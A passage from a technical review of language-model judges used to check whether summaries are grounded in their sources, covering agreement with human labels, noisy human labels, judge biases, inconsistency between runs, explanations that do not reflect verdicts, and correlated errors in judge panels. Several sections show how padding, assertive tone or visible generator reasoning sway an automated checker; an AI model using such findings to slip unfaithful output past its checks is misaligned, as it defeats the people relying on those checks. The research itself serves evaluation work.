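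A study of customer-support notes tested error detection more directly. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, describe a system at Airbnb that writes notes on customers' cases. They had an expert auditor label 522 cases, then compared those labels with the verdicts of a GPT-4o judge and of ordinary human annotators, who made three passes and took the majority. These are the results for whether a note was true to the conversation:

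| | GPT-4o judge | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 73% | 46% |
| Precision of flags | 41% | 33% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 92.9% |

The judge was better than the annotators on every measure and about 15 times faster. It was also better at checking whether the notes recorded the agents' promises to customers, although it caught only 58% of faults of this kind.

The judge was still weak in absolute terms. It missed more than a quarter of the untruthful notes, and nearly three in five of the notes it flagged were truthful. The published figures imply that about 5% of the notes were untruthful, so passing every note would have been about 95% accurate. The comparison supports replacing this kind of annotator with a judge, but not letting the judge reject notes unsupervised.

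*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of judges in medicine, describes another favourable result for a clinical system called VeriFact, which is unrelated to the claim-checking method of the same name mentioned earlier. The system checked statements about 100 patients' hospital stays against their records. At its best, it agreed with clinicians' combined labels on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of smaller claims. The clinicians agreed with one another between 66.6% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the type of statement. Labelling the 13,290 statements took them 1,618 hours, or about seven minutes per statement.

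### Where judges miss errors

Two studies from a research centre in Moscow found good agreement on general qualities and poor agreement on invented content. Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, had six models summarise 30 Russian-language patient records, each 2,000 to 4,600 words long, for radiologists. Groups of three radiologists agreed on ratings for each summary, and the researchers compared these with ratings from six open judge models of 20 to 33 billion parameters.

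One study used Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure agreement between a judge and the radiologists' joint rating. With only these two raters, 0.5 means no correlation. For relevance, rated on a five-point scale, W was between 0.61 and 0.76. For whether a summary contained a hallucination, it was between 0.37 and 0.55, depending on the judge and the prompt.

Yes-or-no ratings contain many ties, which can distort W, so a plain count is easier to interpret. In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues, 2025), experts found nine hallucinations in one model's 30 summaries, and two small judges each identified only two. By contrast, a score that combined one of the judges with older automatic measures had a correlation of 0.688 with the experts' relevance ratings.

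Borisov and colleagues give examples of the judge making mistakes in both directions. It passed a summary which added that a patient abused alcohol, although the record didn't mention this. In another case, it reported that the record contained no chest X-ray from 4 April 2025, although it did. The judge also flagged a summary that gave the diagnosis as non-small-cell lung cancer, where the record said squamous cell carcinoma of the lung, which is one type of it. That flag is debatable, because the summary is correct but seeing that the source supports it requires some medical knowledge.

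Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested a wider range of tasks. They compared six open models (24 to 235 billion parameters) with specialists who had rated German hospital texts. In one task, the models looked for errors in 710 passages from letters that explained treatment recommendations to cancer patients. Two oncologists had reviewed the letters, and a passage counted as faulty if either had marked a major or critical error in it.

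The judges caught between 13% and 90% of the errors. The judge that caught 90% agreed least with the oncologists overall, because it raised so many false alarms. A reasoning version of the same model caught 62%, and its flags were right more often. As in the FACTS test, overall agreement was a poor predictor of which judge would catch the most errors.

Pakull and colleagues had judges score summaries in another task, on criteria adapted from the rubric that Croxford and colleagues used. One judge that matched the experts relatively well, gpt-oss-120b, gave a different score from theirs 57.2% of the time. A difference of one point on a five-point scale may not matter much, but these differences weren't random. On summaries of medical reports, the judge scored accuracy an average of 0.66 points higher than the experts did.

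The nursing summaries show how combining scores for different criteria can hide weak agreement on accuracy. Measured by Gwet's coefficient, a relative of kappa, every judge's agreement with human readers was above 0.9 on whether a summary was easy to understand, but between 0.45 and 0.68 on accuracy. A single figure covering both would look respectable, even though a groundedness check has to measure accuracy.

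Finding the exact words that are wrong is harder still. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) had crowd workers and three models mark the errors in 496 short promotional summaries of hotel descriptions. GPT-4o marked far too many passages, often for reasons that made no sense, while o3-mini marked very few, but those were accurate.

However, the human annotators barely agreed with one another, even though the researchers counted any overlap between two marked passages as agreement. For longer descriptions, the F1 between two groups of people was 0.34, compared with 0.19 and 0.26 between GPT-4o and each group. For shorter descriptions, the F1 was 0.28 between the two groups, and 0.27 and 0.29 between GPT-4o and each group. GPT-4o therefore agreed with people on the shorter descriptions about as well as they agreed with each other, so its low score there is weak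 evidence that it was worse than a person.

### Why the figures differ so much

The studies with the highest agreement mostly measured overall quality, and several of those with the lowest measured how well judges detected particular errors. A judge can score organisation or readability from a general impression of the text, but it can't find a contractor invented by the summariser that way, because the rest of the sentence is correct and the summary reads well.

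A judge's scores also depend on the share of faulty summaries in the test. GPT-5's kappa in the FACTS test, calculated from the counts above, was 0.32 with the second prompt. If half of the responses had been ungrounded, and GPT-5 had made each kind of mistake at the same rate as before, its kappa would have been 0.40 and the precision of its flags would have risen from 40% to 71%. A judge will therefore score higher on a test set with many faults than on ordinary summaries.

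Judges agree with human readers more easily on averages over many summaries than on single verdicts. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) used five models to judge summaries from six sources, one of them human writers, on five datasets. All five judges agreed with human raters that the human-written summaries were more informative and more faithful. In the German audit, Pakull and colleagues found that replacing the experts with a judge changed the winner in 41.7% of comparisons between human-written and model-written summaries. The human-written summaries still won overall, but their share of wins fell from 84.6% with the experts to 66.3% with the judge.

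Long and difficult sources probably lower agreement as well, because the judge has more text to search and more dates and numbers to mix up. But the records in Croxford and colleagues' study were long too, so length can't be the whole explanation.

The clarity of the question seems to matter more. *FACTUM* (2026), a study of false citations, asked its judge only narrow questions about whether a source supports a statement. On 100 judgements, two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71, and the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with them at 0.68. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, the physicians and the judge used the same four defined categories, and kappa was 0.852.

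Genovese and colleagues describe an experiment by Brake and Schaaf that comes closest to isolating this effect. Llama 2 70B checked whether the sections of a clinical note contradicted one another. Its kappa with human reviewers was 1.00 for the patient's gender, 0.79 for age and 0.32 for parts of the body. The judge and the notes were the same for all three questions. In the outage example, people would agree more readily on whether the report mentions a contractor than on whether the summary is "accurate", because accuracy depends on whether they count the refund clause as an error.

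Some of the worst results also come from relatively small models working in Russian or German. Hospitals often use such models because privacy law restricts sending patient records to outside companies. These studies are a good guide to what those hospitals can expect, but they don't show how a leading commercial model would do on the same records.

### How reliable the human labels are

All these figures treat the human label as correct, but people also miss errors and mark errors that aren't there. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that, after two rounds of training, individual annotators were about 77% accurate on long documents. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

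If an annotator who is right 77% of the time labels a test set, a perfect judge would agree with 77% of the labels. A second annotator with the same accuracy, making independent mistakes, would agree with the first 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of the time. An imperfect judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another, and some of the judge's apparent mistakes will be errors in the human labels.

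Careless labels distort a judge's scores even more when faults are rare. At Airbnb, the ordinary annotators found 46% of the untruthful notes, and 33% of their flags were right. If Wu and colleagues had used those annotators' labels as the standard, a judge that always gave the auditor's verdict would seem to catch just 33% of the faults, and only 46% of its flags would match the labels.

The crowd workers who marked errors in hotel summaries did even worse. Schmidtová and colleagues included two examples with obvious errors to check that people were paying attention, and only 24% of the workers passed. Experts at the company reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32 of them. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a statement in a long description marked it as wrong.

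People also seem to be more lenient than the strict rule, under which the invented contractor is enough to make the outage summary ungrounded. A reader might still call the summary faithful overall because two of its three sentences seem fine.

*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) compared two ways of scoring a summary from verdicts on its individual sentences, using four collections of summaries with human labels. Five open models judged every sentence separately, and each judge's score for a summary was either its lowest verdict, which is the strict rule, or the average of its verdicts. In two collections, the average correlated better with the human labels for all five judges. In the other two, it did so for three of the five. With the most accurate judge, Qwen3 32B, the correlations on the largest collection were 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the strict rule.

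The judges' own mistakes could produce the same pattern, because a false alarm on one sentence affects the strict rule much more than the average. Zhang and colleagues calculated how high the judges' error rate would have to be to explain the result. They then labelled 492 sentences by hand and found that every judge's error rate was below that level.

The result doesn't prove that readers tolerate errors they have noticed. A reader who overlooks some unsupported sentences will flag a summary with three of them more often than a summary with one, which would also make the labels resemble an average. The correlations are also low, so neither rule predicts the human labels well.

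All five judges sometimes flagged the same sentence or sentences in a summary that people had labelled faithful. A reviewer checked up to 25 such summaries in each test set and confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unsupported. Some were only website boilerplate that had been included in the summary by mistake, but others contained invented facts or the wrong names. The share of "faithful" summaries with an error that all five judges reported ranged from 2% in one test set to 40% in another, so some test sets are much less trustworthy than others.

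In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) rechecked the labels of SummEval and the CNN part of QAGS, the two collections of news summaries from earlier sections. They ran GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges, then had two people review cases where the judges and the label didn't all agree. When both judges contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the judges in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS and 55 of 63 from SummEval. In 34 of the SummEval cases, both judges had flagged a summary labeled sound, and the reviewers agreed with the judges in all 34.

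The reviewers were two of the researchers, and they could read the judges' explanations before deciding, so a persuasive explanation may have swayed them. But they didn't simply defer to the models, since they sided with GPT-5 mini in only 4 of the 22 cases where it alone disagreed with the label. Replacing the disputed labels raised the judges' accuracy by 2 to 9 percentage points. The true effect could be smaller, because Atasoy and colleagues didn't recheck the labels that both judges agreed with, and some of those may be wrong.

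Some of GPT-5's 69 false alarms in the FACTS test may therefore be real faults that the raters missed. If 30 of them were, the precision of its flags would be 66% instead of 40%. Faults that both the raters and the judge missed would make the judge look better than it is.

### Judges released in 2026

Every judge named so far dates from 2025 or earlier, even in studies published as late as November 2026. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues tested newer judges in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026). They had nine models turn small sets of facts into a few sentences of English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. The researchers scored 648 of these texts for faithfulness from 1 to 5 and compared their scores with those of four judge models.

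The study measured agreement with a weighted kappa, in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. It refined the judges' prompt on 540 of the 648 texts and set aside the other 108 for testing.

| Judge | Weighted kappa, 540 texts | Weighted kappa, 108 new texts | Same score as people, new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0.776 | 0.755 | 70.4% |
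| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 48.1% |

With only 108 new texts, the four best results are too close to rank. DeepSeek did clearly worse, even though Kochelka and colleagues had refined the prompt using its answers on the first set of texts. Its agreement with human readers fell sharply on the new texts, which suggests that the prompt fitted the first set too closely.

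DeepSeek's weakness also affected a comparison testing whether models are less faithful when the facts they receive are false. False facts lowered the average score by 0.05 points with Kimi K3 as the judge and by 0.18 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek had been within one point of the human score 81% of the time on the first 540 texts, but that result did not show that it would exaggerate this difference more than threefold.

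The newer judges' results are encouraging, but the task was easier than checking a summary. Each source contained at most nine short facts, while the FACTS documents or a patient's record contain thousands of words. The scores also covered obvious failures, such as writing in the wrong language. In Upper Sorbian, the small models' texts averaged 1.4 out of 5, and a judge can easily agree with people that such texts are bad.

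## Biases of judges, and whether a panel removes them

Agreement figures show how often a judge is wrong, but not why. Some mistakes are random and largely cancel out when a team averages over many summaries. Others come from bias, where something irrelevant, such as a summary's length or the model that wrote it, pushes the verdict in one direction. Averaging doesn't remove a bias, and a second judge with the same bias won't reveal it.

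Researchers usually measure a bias by changing an irrelevant feature, keeping everything else the same and counting how many verdicts change. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore sent each original prompt twice. If padding a response changes 12% of a judge's verdicts and repeating the prompt changes 4%, they would estimate the bias at 8 percentage points.

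In most of these experiments, the judge compares two texts and picks the better one. A run-time check normally evaluates one summary, so some biases can't affect it, and others may be weaker than the published figures suggest.

### Order of presentation

A judge that compares two summaries may favour the one shown first or the one shown last. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four open models summarise 200 recent science articles from the Guardian. Four judges then compared the summaries in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, their choice changed with the order on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt.

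The favoured position usually depended on the layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article: the first if the article came before the summaries, and the second if it came after them. Zarei and colleagues suspect that judges use position as a tie-breaker when they see little difference in quality. When the researchers let the judges answer "equal" and had them assess each criterion before choosing, disagreements between the two orders fell by 44% to 65%.

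Stronger judges mostly have less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of chat responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each position almost exactly half the time, while Qwen 3 8B chose one position 69% of the time. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found strong order effects in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and almost none in models that reason at length. Five judges released in 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly ever changed their verdicts when Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of the responses.

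A recent judge can still favor a summary because of its position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used SummEval's news summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent answers on 908 pairs when the order was swapped, and on 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was inconsistent on only 142 pairs. A team that compares summaries should therefore run both orders, even with a recent judge.

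The order of the rubric can bias a judge even when it scores only one summary. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges tend to prefer scores listed at particular positions in the rubric. If one prompt covers several criteria, their order also changes the scores. Averaging over a few random orders reduced the error for most models. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, report a similar effect of rubric order and add that the labels used for the scores also matter. If a team keeps its rubric unchanged, the bias is constant, and the team can offset it by moving the pass mark.

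### Length and confident style

In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons when the generators had no length limit, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then limited every summary to about 10% of its article's length. Asking for that length didn't work (one generator hit the target range in 7% of its first drafts), so a program counted the words and sent drafts back until they were within the range. The longer summary still won 57% of the time, although winners were now only about one word longer.

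Some of those wins may have been deserved, because thirteen extra words are enough to mention that 300 customers are still waiting for refunds. Without human labels, we can't tell how often the extra words improved the summary.

A cleaner test adds words without adding content. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had a model write two paraphrases of the same summary, then padded one with repetition. With a plain prompt, the share of verdicts favouring the padded version rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The five judges had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so a larger judge might well do better.

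The best evidence on length bias in scoring single texts comes from *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), in which judges scored 5,364 responses one at a time. Longer responses got higher scores, but the link almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for human scores of the same responses. The judges favored longer responses about as much as people did, either because those responses were better or because people have the same bias.

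Claim-by-claim scoring favours padding even if the judge is unbiased. If the generator adds four true but pointless claims to the outage summary, the score rises from 83% to 90%, even though the summary still includes the invented contractor.

Style can affect a verdict much as length does. When Tapwal and colleagues made one paraphrase more assertive instead of longer, the plain judges moved towards it by 4 to 11 points again. Lukassen and colleagues found that tone had a much larger effect on typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Rewriting the better of two responses in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Ordinary language-model judges from 2026 were less biased overall.

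Both experiments compared pairs, so the effect on a single summary is unknown, but a judge could favor a confident summary without a second one to compare it with. This bias matters for groundedness because a generator that drops "probably" makes its summary both more assertive and less faithful. A judge that rewards assertiveness will tend to miss this kind of error, as in the clinical note that turned a doctor's guess about a contusion into a diagnosis.

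### Reasoning that the judge can see

Many generators now reason before they answer, and a developer might pass that reasoning to the judge, hoping to improve its verdict. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested this on 500 factual questions. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had answered only 23.2% of them correctly. Judges received each answer first alone, then with the reasoning behind it.

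With the reasoning in view, Qwen3-8B as a judge accepted 88.0% of the answers, up from 57.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went the other way, from 43.0% to 18.8%. The published shares can be converted into error rates:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | Wrong answers accepted: with reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer only | Right answers rejected: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
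| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weak judge took fluent reasoning as a sign that the answer was right. The strong judge found errors in the reasoning and rejected most of the wrong answers, but it also rejected many right answers that the generator had reached through faulty reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, its reasoning made every judge more lenient, including the strong ones.

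Tu and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning with four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, and left the answers unchanged. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18% when the statements came at the beginning, but only to 39% when they came at the end. GPT-4o had evidently accepted some answers partly because the reasoning read smoothly.

These judges saw one answer at a time, so the bias can affect a check on a single summary. It would probably be weaker there, because the judges in this experiment had no source to consult and weren't allowed to reason for themselves. A developer can avoid it altogether by giving the judge only the source and the finished summary.

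### The judge's own knowledge

A groundedness judge should compare the summary with the source, but facts it learned in training can override what the source says.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studied judges that mark answers against a reference answer. The researchers replaced the reference with a different one, which changed the correct mark. The judges were almost as accurate as before when the new reference matched their beliefs, so they could follow the instructions, but they often relied on their own knowledge when the reference contradicted it. *Task Matters* (2025) reports the same tendency in GPT-4o and warns that stronger models may have more of it, though its evidence about judging comes from reading individual cases rather than from a count.

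This bias affects groundedness most directly, because it can lead a judge to check whether a claim is true instead of whether the source supports it. Suppose a company's report gives the wrong year for its own founding, and the generator corrects it. The summary is true but ungrounded, and a judge that learned the correct year in training may pass it. If the generator copies the wrong year instead, the same judge may flag a grounded summary. The outage report carries less risk, because no model learned in training who changed the configuration. The risk is higher for sources about famous subjects and for sources that replace older knowledge, such as a new dosing guideline.

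It is better to instruct the judge to use general knowledge to interpret the source, but never as evidence for a claim, than to exclude that knowledge entirely. A judge may need medical knowledge to recognise a correct paraphrase, as the lung-cancer diagnosis in the Moscow study showed. A team can test whether this instruction works by changing a well-known fact in both the source and the summary, which should leave the verdict the same.

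### Preference for its own output

The obvious way to look for self-preference is to see whether a judge gives its own summaries higher scores than other models' summaries. But a good model's summaries may deserve higher scores. Spiliopoulou and colleagues separate the two explanations with a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes to a score. Slightly simplified, it is:

judge's score = a + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family

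"Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the response and 0 otherwise. "Family" is 1 if a different model from the same line, such as another Claude or another GPT, wrote it. The term a accounts for the judge's general strictness, which differed widely between GPT-4o and o3-mini in the hotel study by Schmidtová and colleagues. β measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. γ is the self-bias, the bonus a judge gives its own responses when people rate them no higher than other models' responses. λ is the bonus it gives to responses from other models in its family.

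The paper illustrates this with β = 0.8, γ = 0.25 and a = 0. If people give two responses 0.5 each, the judge gives the other model's response 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. Now suppose the judge writes worse than the other model, and people give the judge's responses 0.3 and the other model's 0.6. The judge then gives its own responses 0.49 and the other model's 0.48. Anyone who looked only at those scores would find no favouritism, although the bias is still 0.25.

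In the main experiment, nine models answered 596 prompts, 200 of which came from collections of news summaries. Three trained people scored every response on six criteria, including faithfulness and completeness, and the same nine models acted as judges. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own responses, most of all for faithfulness.

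The effects were small. A typical self-bias was around 0.02 on a scale that ends at 1, or about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and for most models it was smaller on summaries than on open questions. A bias of that size could reverse the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose scores differed by about as much, but it would rarely change whether one summary passes. The estimate also depends on the human scores. If a judge gives higher scores to a style that makes no difference to people's scores, and writes in that style itself, the regression counts that preference as self-bias.

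Other work suggests that much of what looks like self-preference is uncertainty. If a judge's own response is the worse of two, the task was probably hard for that model, and it may be guessing when it judges. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the judge's inferior response with an equally inferior one from another model and ran the comparison again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference. Across their experiments, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent bias.

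No self-preference remained on news summaries. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries of CNN articles a 49% chance of being better, about 18 points less than it gave other models' inferior summaries. This result rests on only 59 comparisons, and GPT-5 decided which summary was better. Zarei and colleagues also found no overall self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b, which served as both a generator and a judge. A real bias remained on some other tasks. Qwen2.5 72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions.

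*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found harmful self-preference mainly where the judge couldn't do the task itself. For a groundedness check, that inability may matter more than favouritism, because a model that would have written "refunds have been issued" itself may see nothing wrong with the clause, whoever wrote it. Choosing a judge from a different developer is an easy precaution against a small bias, but the judge may still miss what the generator missed. The prompt also shouldn't name the generator, since several of the typed decision models tested by Lukassen and colleagues sided with whatever was attributed to a famous model.

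### The same judge, asked again

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three judges each evaluate the same summaries three times, with the same prompt and settings. The summaries came from SummaC, a collection with human labels for groundedness. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa. They also measured balanced accuracy for a single run, the majority verdict of three runs, and a run with sampling switched off (temperature 0).

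| Judge | Agreement with itself | Balanced accuracy, one run | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

If a judge flags half of all summaries, an alpha of 0.79 means that running the check again would change the verdict on about 11% of them. The weakest judge's alpha of 0.33 means that about 34% would change. This inconsistency fully affects run-time checks because the summaries arrive one at a time.

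Switching off sampling hardly changed the judges' accuracy in Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests. They conclude that it lowers accuracy, but the losses in their table are 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the usual variation between runs. Fixing a judge's answer hides its uncertainty without reducing it, and it isn't always possible, since Zarei and colleagues found that their two reasoning judges still varied at temperature 0. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points but took three times as much computation. All three models are open ones from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest also varied least between runs.

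### Whether the written reasons produced the verdict

A judge's explanation is useful to a reviewer only if it reflects what the verdict was based on. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) concludes that judges' verdicts are often consistent but based on factors their explanations don't mention. Tapwal and colleagues tested this. If a judge's reasons come from the texts, changing something outside the texts should not change the verdict or the reasons.

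The judges compared two paraphrases by the same model, so neither deserved to win. To test whether labels affected the verdict, the researchers labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the output of an older extraction program, then changed the labels but not the texts. In one version, after the judge gave its verdict, they told it that the labels were the wrong way round. Judges with a plain prompt then changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, though some may have done so only because the correction implied that their first answer was wrong.

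The researchers also found that the judges rewrote much of their explanations even when changing the labels didn't change the verdict. The reported size of this effect is hard to believe, because by the paper's own formula the old and new explanations would have less in common than two unrelated texts. A change in wording also doesn't prove that the reasoning changed. A more telling result is that Mistral 7B's explanations leaned towards the language of the label in about 43% of these cases, although three of the other four judges did so in 10% or fewer.

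Other results were mixed. With a plain prompt, one set of labels shifted verdicts towards it, but the reversed set had almost no effect, which is odd if the judges were simply following labels. The results have no confidence intervals. The test can also expose a fault in a judge but can't rule one out, because a judge whose reasons stay the same when the labels change might still have reached its verdict in some other way.

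The paper's remedy is to make the judge collect evidence before scoring. The judge first writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them. It then scores using only those notes, which it can no longer edit. Reversals after the correction fell to between 5% and 22%, and padding or a confident tone moved verdicts by 2 points at most. Merely listing the criteria in the prompt didn't help. Judges given that prompt moved towards the padded summary by 9 to 14 points, which was more than judges given the plain prompt did.

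The same procedure suits a single summary. The judge first copies out the source's sentences about refunds, "3,900 had been refunded; the other 300 are still waiting", and then decides whether the summary's clause is fair. A person who reviews the flag should check the quotation against the source and give little weight to the judge's argument.

### Why nine judges count as about two

The natural remedy for a biased or erratic judge is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 51% of the time and exactly two are right 38% of the time, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. Judges from different developers should also have different quirks. FACTS Grounding uses judges from two developers, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a mixed panel for teams that have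 no human scores.

Verga and colleagues made the best-known case for panels in 2024. They found that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed a single large judge on six datasets, according to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli's own experiment examines the assumption behind panels, that the judges' mistakes are independent.

Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each labelled 1,000 items from three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads a short text and a statement, and decides whether the text entails the statement, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

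Kohli recorded each judge's mistakes as 1 and correct labels as 0, then calculated the correlation φ between the records of each pair of judges. φ is 0 when two judges' mistakes are independent and 1 when they fail on exactly the same items. On MNLI, the 36 pairs had an average φ of 0.391.

A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes. If k judges have errors with variance v, and each pair has correlation φ, the average of their errors has variance v × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k. For n independent judges, the variance would be v / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

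n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the effective number of independent votes is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18, so nine judges make the result about as stable as two independent judges would. Five judges are equivalent to 1.95 independent votes, and no panel with the same correlation could exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The formula describes the spread of an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote, so Kohli also simulated nine judges that had the same individual error rates but made mistakes independently.

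| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average φ | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the nine-judge majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Simulated majority with independent mistakes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The panel scored 0.2 points higher than its best member on MNLI, which is within the noise, and lower on the other two datasets. This is consistent with the findings of Verga and colleagues, who, by Kohli's account, compared panels with the average judge. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, and the panel scored 4.5 points higher. Without labelled data, a team can't tell which judge is best, so a panel protects it from picking a bad one. If the team can identify the best judge, that judge alone may do as well as the panel.

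Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it would be if judges made mistakes independently. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 290 of those labels (90.9%) were right. With independent mistakes, about 99.98% would have been right. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, so a split panel is still a useful warning.

Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.389 for pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.603. Taking only the best judge from each of the seven developers lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking all nine judges to reason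 step by step raised the average correlation (φ) to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. More elaborate vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a plain majority vote on another.

Ambiguous items explain some, but not most, of the correlation. On the MNLI items where at least 80% of people had agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes. People's labels are correlated too. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. One likely cause of the correlation between models is that they learn similar shortcuts. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) reports that judges write sophisticated critiques but base their scores on the same surface features, so they agree without assessing the substance.

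Checking entailment is close to what a groundedness judge does with each claim. With the source as the text and the claim as the statement, "entails" means supported, "contradicts" means contradicted, and "neither" means that the source doesn't address the claim, as with the contractor. *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, by Tran, McCarthy and colleagues, used a small entailment model this way to check whether cited documents supported the sentences of generated reports. The model came first among the systems entered in a competition to reproduce a human ranking of report generators. Its rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.56, compared with 0.22 for ranking by length alone.

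Kohli's items differ from summaries in ways that could change the numbers. The texts are short, so the judges never had to search a long document, and mistakes in searching might be more or less correlated than mistakes in interpretation. Kohli also deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, which are harder than most claims in an outage summary. On a test with clearer answers, in which judges picked the better of two responses, the panel was 92.7% accurate, compared with 95.5% for its best member, and was still worth only 1.99 votes.

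Whether a panel removes a bias depends on how many of its members have it. Self-preference differs from judge to judge, so a panel dilutes it. For example, if one judge in three adds 0.02 to the scores of its own family's summaries, the panel's average rises by less than 0.01. A panel doesn't remove a bias that its judges share. In the test with pairs of responses, all nine judges tended to favour the first one, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. Similarly, if three judges all accept "refunds have been issued" just because the source mentions refunds, the panel passes the summary unanimously.

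## What a larger judge adds and what it costs

Instead of adding more judges, a team can pay for one better judge, usually a larger model, which costs more per token it reads. Replacing a very small judge with a mid-sized one helps a lot. Upgrading from a mid-sized judge to the most expensive model available helps much less on average, and mostly makes the check stricter.

### Six prompted judges on the same summaries

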